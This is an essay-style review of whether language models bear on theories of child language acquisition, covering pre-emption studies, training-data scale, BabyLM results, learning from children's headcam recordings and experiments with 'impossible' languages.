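In her 2024 article, Goldberg counts the advances in transformers among the reasons the constructionist approach is more relevant than ever. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the models strengthen the case for usage-based theories, which had always been hard to turn into working systems. They give the example of grammatical subjects. In 2021, Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues examined the internal states of a language model and found that it distinguished subjects from objects by degrees. The model represented the subject of "The dog was chased" as less subject-like than the subject of "The dog chased the cat". Many usage-based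 linguists had long said that grammatical categories have fuzzy boundaries like this.

Language models are harder to reconcile with Tomasello's emphasis on reading intentions, because they learn the form of a language very well without seeing anyone point at things. He may still be right about children, who hear far less language than the models are trained on.

### Do models learn what not to say?

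Pre-emption is a harder test, because the evidence lies in what speakers avoid saying. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, looked for it in 14 models, using 120 combinations of verbs and constructions. English speakers say "gave the library the books" but not "donated the library the books". The researchers measured surprisal, which rises by one bit each time a word becomes half as likely, and took the difference between the two ways of saying the same thing:

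$$\Delta S=S(\text{donated the library the books})-S(\text{donated the books to the library})$$

For Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the average difference was 2.41 bits per word for verbs that strongly favour one form, and 0.33 for verbs like "give" that allow both. The differences correlated at 0.79 with people's choices in a large earlier study. In a family of models trained on the same text, the correlation rose with model size, from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion.

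Entrenchment could explain this too, if a model assigns low probability to any unfamiliar use of a familiar verb. Guo and colleagues therefore compared 20 verbs that have a clear competing form with 20 equally common verbs that don't. The difference was 2.36 bits for the verbs with a competitor and 0.91 for the others, as pre-emption predicts. They then trained a small GPT-2 model further. Tripling how often the conventional form appeared raised $\Delta S$ by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unconventional form lowered it by only 0.29. They took this asymmetry as a sign of pre-emption, but conceded that it might arise because the model's original training text already favoured the conventional forms.

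A month later, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) reported in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* that models do not pre-empt. The study used adjectives like "asleep", which English speakers avoid putting before a noun, and near-synonyms like "sleeping", which can go there. In 2011 Jeremy Boyd and Goldberg had found that people extend this restriction, though less strongly, to invented adjectives that begin with "a". Bonial and colleagues gave several models similar adjectives, including invented ones such as "asneld" and "blelming". The table gives the share of cases in which people or models put the adjective before the noun.

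| | Real, like "asleep" | Real, like "sleeping" | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, like "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2011) | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |

With real words, the models show the same restriction as people. With invented words it mostly disappears, and in GPT-5.4 it reverses slightly. When the researchers asked directly, the models could nearly always identify which invented words belonged with "asleep", but they didn't use that category when choosing between sentences. Each model's percentages are based on 40 items, so a 5-point gap is a difference of two items. People also produced their own descriptions, whereas the models chose between two sentences. Even so, none of the models came close to the 26-point gap that people showed with invented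 words.

The same models did extend other patterns to invented words. When the earlier sentences showed that a "glempkit" was a container, most models preferred "he sipped the glempkit", meaning its contents, to a sentence that treated an invented substance as a container. GPT-5.4 chose the first sentence 75% of the time, and people chose it 94% of the time. Bonial and colleagues conclude that models generalise from what people say but not from what people avoid saying.

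The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that models avoid familiar words in the wrong constructions, and Guo and colleagues didn't test invented words. It is still unclear whether pre-emption causes the avoidance.

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) addressed this in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* by training small transformers from scratch on altered versions of a 26-million-word collection of conversations between children and their caregivers. For one version, they removed every sentence like "Tom made me laugh". For the other, they removed the same number of sentences that used "laugh" in other ways. If pre-emption were at work, models trained on the first version should have rated "Tom laughed me" as more acceptable than models trained on the second did. Instead they generally rated it as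 less acceptable, and the results for "go", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile" mostly gave no better support to pre-emption.

The likely explanation is that many verbs, such as "boil", appear in both constructions ("boil the water" and "make the water boil"). The models learned that the two constructions go together, so training on "made me laugh" made "laughed me" more likely. Wang and colleagues tested the models just before and just after training on such sentences, and found that the probabilities of the two forms tended to rise and fall together. When the researchers removed all 7,452 sentences of the "made me laugh" kind, for every verb, from the training data, the models did behave as pre-emption predicts, but only weakly.

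Wang and colleagues also object that measures like $\Delta S$ can suggest that a model has learned to avoid the unconventional form even though that form has become more likely. For example, if extra training lowers the surprisal of the conventional form from 4 bits to 3, and that of the unconventional form from 5 to 4.7, $\Delta S$ rises from 1 to 1.7. This objection undermines the extra-training experiment of Guo and colleagues, because tripling the occurrences of the conventional form is bound to make that form more likely. It does not affect their finding that models and people prefer the same forms.

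Wang and colleagues had few examples. "Smile" appeared in the relevant construction only 15 times in the collection, so removing those sentences was unlikely to have a large effect. Their models also had no information about the situations in which people spoke. If pre-emption depends on knowing what the speaker meant, a small model trained only on transcripts may be unable to learn it.

### How much more text a model reads

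The most common objection to all this evidence is the amount of text involved. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, which makes 10 to 35 million by their fifth birthday. Large models usually train on trillions. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 7 million words a year, a child would need this long to hear as many:

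$$\frac{11\times10^{12}}{7\times10^{6}}\approx1.6\ \text{million years}$$

The comparison exaggerates the gap for grammar, because models also use their text to learn chemistry, programming and dozens of languages. In 2019 Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, nearly all of it concerning words and their meanings, with only around a thousand bits for syntax. If that is even roughly right, a model might need only a small part of its text to learn the grammar. Researchers can test this by training models on less text.

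### Training on a child's supply of words

Since 2023, teams in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, have trained language models on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a stricter version. At the rate estimated above, a child would take between 14 and 50 years to hear 100 million words, so the stricter limit better matches what a young child hears.

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winning models in the first round outperformed Llama 2 on the organisers' tests, although Llama 2 had trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The tests concentrate on grammar and basic language understanding, so the small models may not have matched Llama 2 in other abilities. But the result suggests that large models don't need most of their training text to learn grammar.

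But the small models had an advantage over a child, because they could go through all their text repeatedly. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that performance rose strongly with computation, even though the amount of text was fixed. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the organisers have since limited models to ten passes through the text, though there is still no limit on computation. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word contest on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and adjusted which words to hide as training went on, which nobody suggests is how children learn.

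Training models on text closer to what children hear has helped less than one might expect. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study of English, French and German in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar. It also reports that only 39% of the words in the original BabyLM collections came from sources like conversation and children's speech. Almost all of this research has used English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a 2026 contest for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

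Success after training on 10 million words would also mean something different from success after training on 10 trillion. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with little data, what a model learns depends mostly on its own biases, which come from its design, training procedure and starting connection strengths. A small-data model that learns English grammar therefore tells us about children only if there is separate reason to think children have similar biases. Nativists could call such a bias an inborn constraint, though emergentists never denied that inborn constraints exist.

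### Recordings from a child's viewpoint

Several groups have trained networks on what particular children saw and heard, using recordings from small cameras that babies wore on their heads for a few hours a week. In 2023 Wentao Wang, Brenden Lake and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Elman's 1990 one, using the speech that one such child heard. Their networks learned to predict the next word, and in doing so came to separate nouns from verbs and to put words for animals, clothes and parts of the body into separate groups.

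The next step was to connect words with things. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and two colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's recordings. The network learned to match still frames from the video with what people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the matching one 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It had no built-in assumptions about what words mean and could not follow anyone's gaze.

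A result from one child's recordings might not hold for other children. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data, from all three children in the collection, and again found that networks could learn words from each child's recordings. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a larger collection, with more than 800 hours from 31 children, but notes that questions remain about how robust and general this kind of learning is.

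These networks learned mostly the names of things a child can see, the easiest part of a vocabulary. Nobody has yet shown that pictures help a network learn grammar from the number of words a child hears. The second BabyLM Challenge invited teams to combine text with images, and none beat the organisers' baseline models. The available methods don't yet make much use of the senses and surroundings that the emergentists thought so important.

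### Whether the models refute Chomsky

In his 2023 paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for more sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and it produced them readily. He argued that language models learn syntax and meaning together, from statistics, with no inborn grammar. They also make an exact prediction about every sentence, which no theory from generative linguistics does. Piantadosi thought that this made the models better theories of language.

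Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied in the same year. They wrote that Chomsky's question was how children learn so much from so little, and that a machine that needs thousands of times as much text is no answer to it. They compared using language models to understand people with using aeroplanes to understand how birds fly. They also argued that a theory has to explain as well as predict, and that a network with billions of connection strengths explains nothing until someone works out what it is doing. They added that nobody can judge whether a model's grammar matches a person's without an account of what people know, which linguists provide.

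The tests do depend on linguistics, since researchers could look for filler-gap dependencies in a network only because generative linguists had described them. Piantadosi's title also claims too much. The models refute the view, held by many linguists, that no general learner could get grammar from the statistics of text. They also remove one of the main reasons for believing that children have an inborn grammar, but they don't show that this belief is false.

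Futrell and Mahowald take a position between the two. They accept that models learn from far more text than children do, and that models are not a complete theory of language. But they reject the comparison with aeroplanes, citing research on vision. Networks that engineers built to recognise objects turned out to have units that respond much like cells in the primate visual system. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins suggest this happens because a hard problem has few good solutions, so different systems tend to arrive at similar ones. Futrell and Mahowald think language is hard in this sense. It may be, but the evidence is less clear than for vision, partly because no other animal has a language that researchers could study in the same detail.

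Their most original argument concerns the nativist inference that, because many grammars fit what a child hears, the learner must be unable to consider most of the wrong ones. Statisticians used to reason similarly about flexible models, because as a model becomes more flexible, its errors on new examples first fall and then rise as it starts to memorise its data. In the late 2010s researchers found that if they kept making networks larger, the errors often fell again, a pattern they call double descent. The usual explanation is that large networks can represent bad solutions, but training tends to lead to simple ones. Elman had worried in 1993 that a more powerful network would have more false solutions available. It does, but training seems to lead to them less often than he expected.

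A learner can therefore have a useful bias without a strict limit on what it can learn. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that inborn restrictions on grammar are still possible but no longer look logically necessary. They add that building grammatical structure into networks has made learning somewhat more efficient, but the networks still need far more language than children do. They think it is now up to nativists to produce a system that learns a language from as many words as a child gets, which is a fair challenge, though emergentists can't meet it yet either.

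### Languages that people might be unable to learn

Chomsky himself objects that the models learn too easily. No known language has a rule that depends on counting words, such as one that puts "not" after the third word of every sentence. Chomsky holds that people can't acquire such "impossible" languages in the normal way. If a model learns them as readily as English, he argues, then we can learn nothing from its success with English about why human languages are the way they are. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers supported this argument in 2020 with recurrent networks that learned agreement in several unnatural languages.

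In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim with transformers. They made several altered versions of a 100-million-word sample of English and trained a GPT-2 model on each. Some versions scrambled the word order and others reversed it. In another, each verb lost its ending, and a marker for singular or plural appeared four words later. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, and the researchers concluded that the claim was wrong.

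Critics objected that scrambling destroys information, which makes a language harder for any learner. Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had compared the counting language with the wrong alternative, a version in which the marker came straight after the verb. Linguists think the rules of real grammars refer to phrases, but neither of these rules does, and the nearer marker may be easier just because it is nearer. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that the researchers ranked their languages from less to more impossible without any theory of what makes one more impossible than another.

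The newer results conflict. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the same method to more languages and found no stable boundary between real languages and their altered versions. GPT-2 learned both in much the same way, and often did better on the altered ones. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers (2025) replied to Futrell and Mahowald that the impossible languages that models struggle to learn are simply the more complex or random ones. Bowers argued that if models easily learn any other impossible language, that is enough to disqualify them as theories of human learning.

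On the other side, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained small GPT-2 models and found a large difference. The final loss was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 for a version whose negation followed a rule based on odd and even numbers, and 1.81 for a reversed version. The last figure is suspiciously high. The probability of a whole text is the same whichever end one starts from, as a text of two words shows:

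$$P(a)\,P(b\mid a)=P(b)\,P(a\mid b)$$

If only the order of the tokens changes, an ideal predictor would do equally well in both directions. In 2024 Vassilis Papadopoulos and colleagues found that real models do only slightly worse on reversed text. If the loss on reversed text is more than twice as high as on normal text, the cause is probably something about the experiment, such as how the program divided the reversed text into tokens, and not a deep bias toward natural language.

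All these experiments also lack a good human comparison. Futrell and Mahowald found very little evidence about which languages people can't learn. In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language to a man who was exceptionally good at learning languages. He seems to have mastered some of its supposedly impossible rules, but not one that involved counting words. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real and unnatural rules for Italian and Japanese. The speakers learned both kinds equally accurately, although their brain activity differed between the two. Until researchers know which languages people can't learn, they can't judge a model by whether it learns those languages.

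This matters less for emergentism than for nativism, because emergentists attribute what languages have in common partly to the limits of speakers' memory. Speakers might well abandon a rule that made them count four words after every verb, even if their children could learn it. A transformer doesn't have this limit, because it has access to thousands of words at once. Its success with a counting rule is therefore not evidence against emergentism, but its behavior also can't by itself explain why no language has such a rule.
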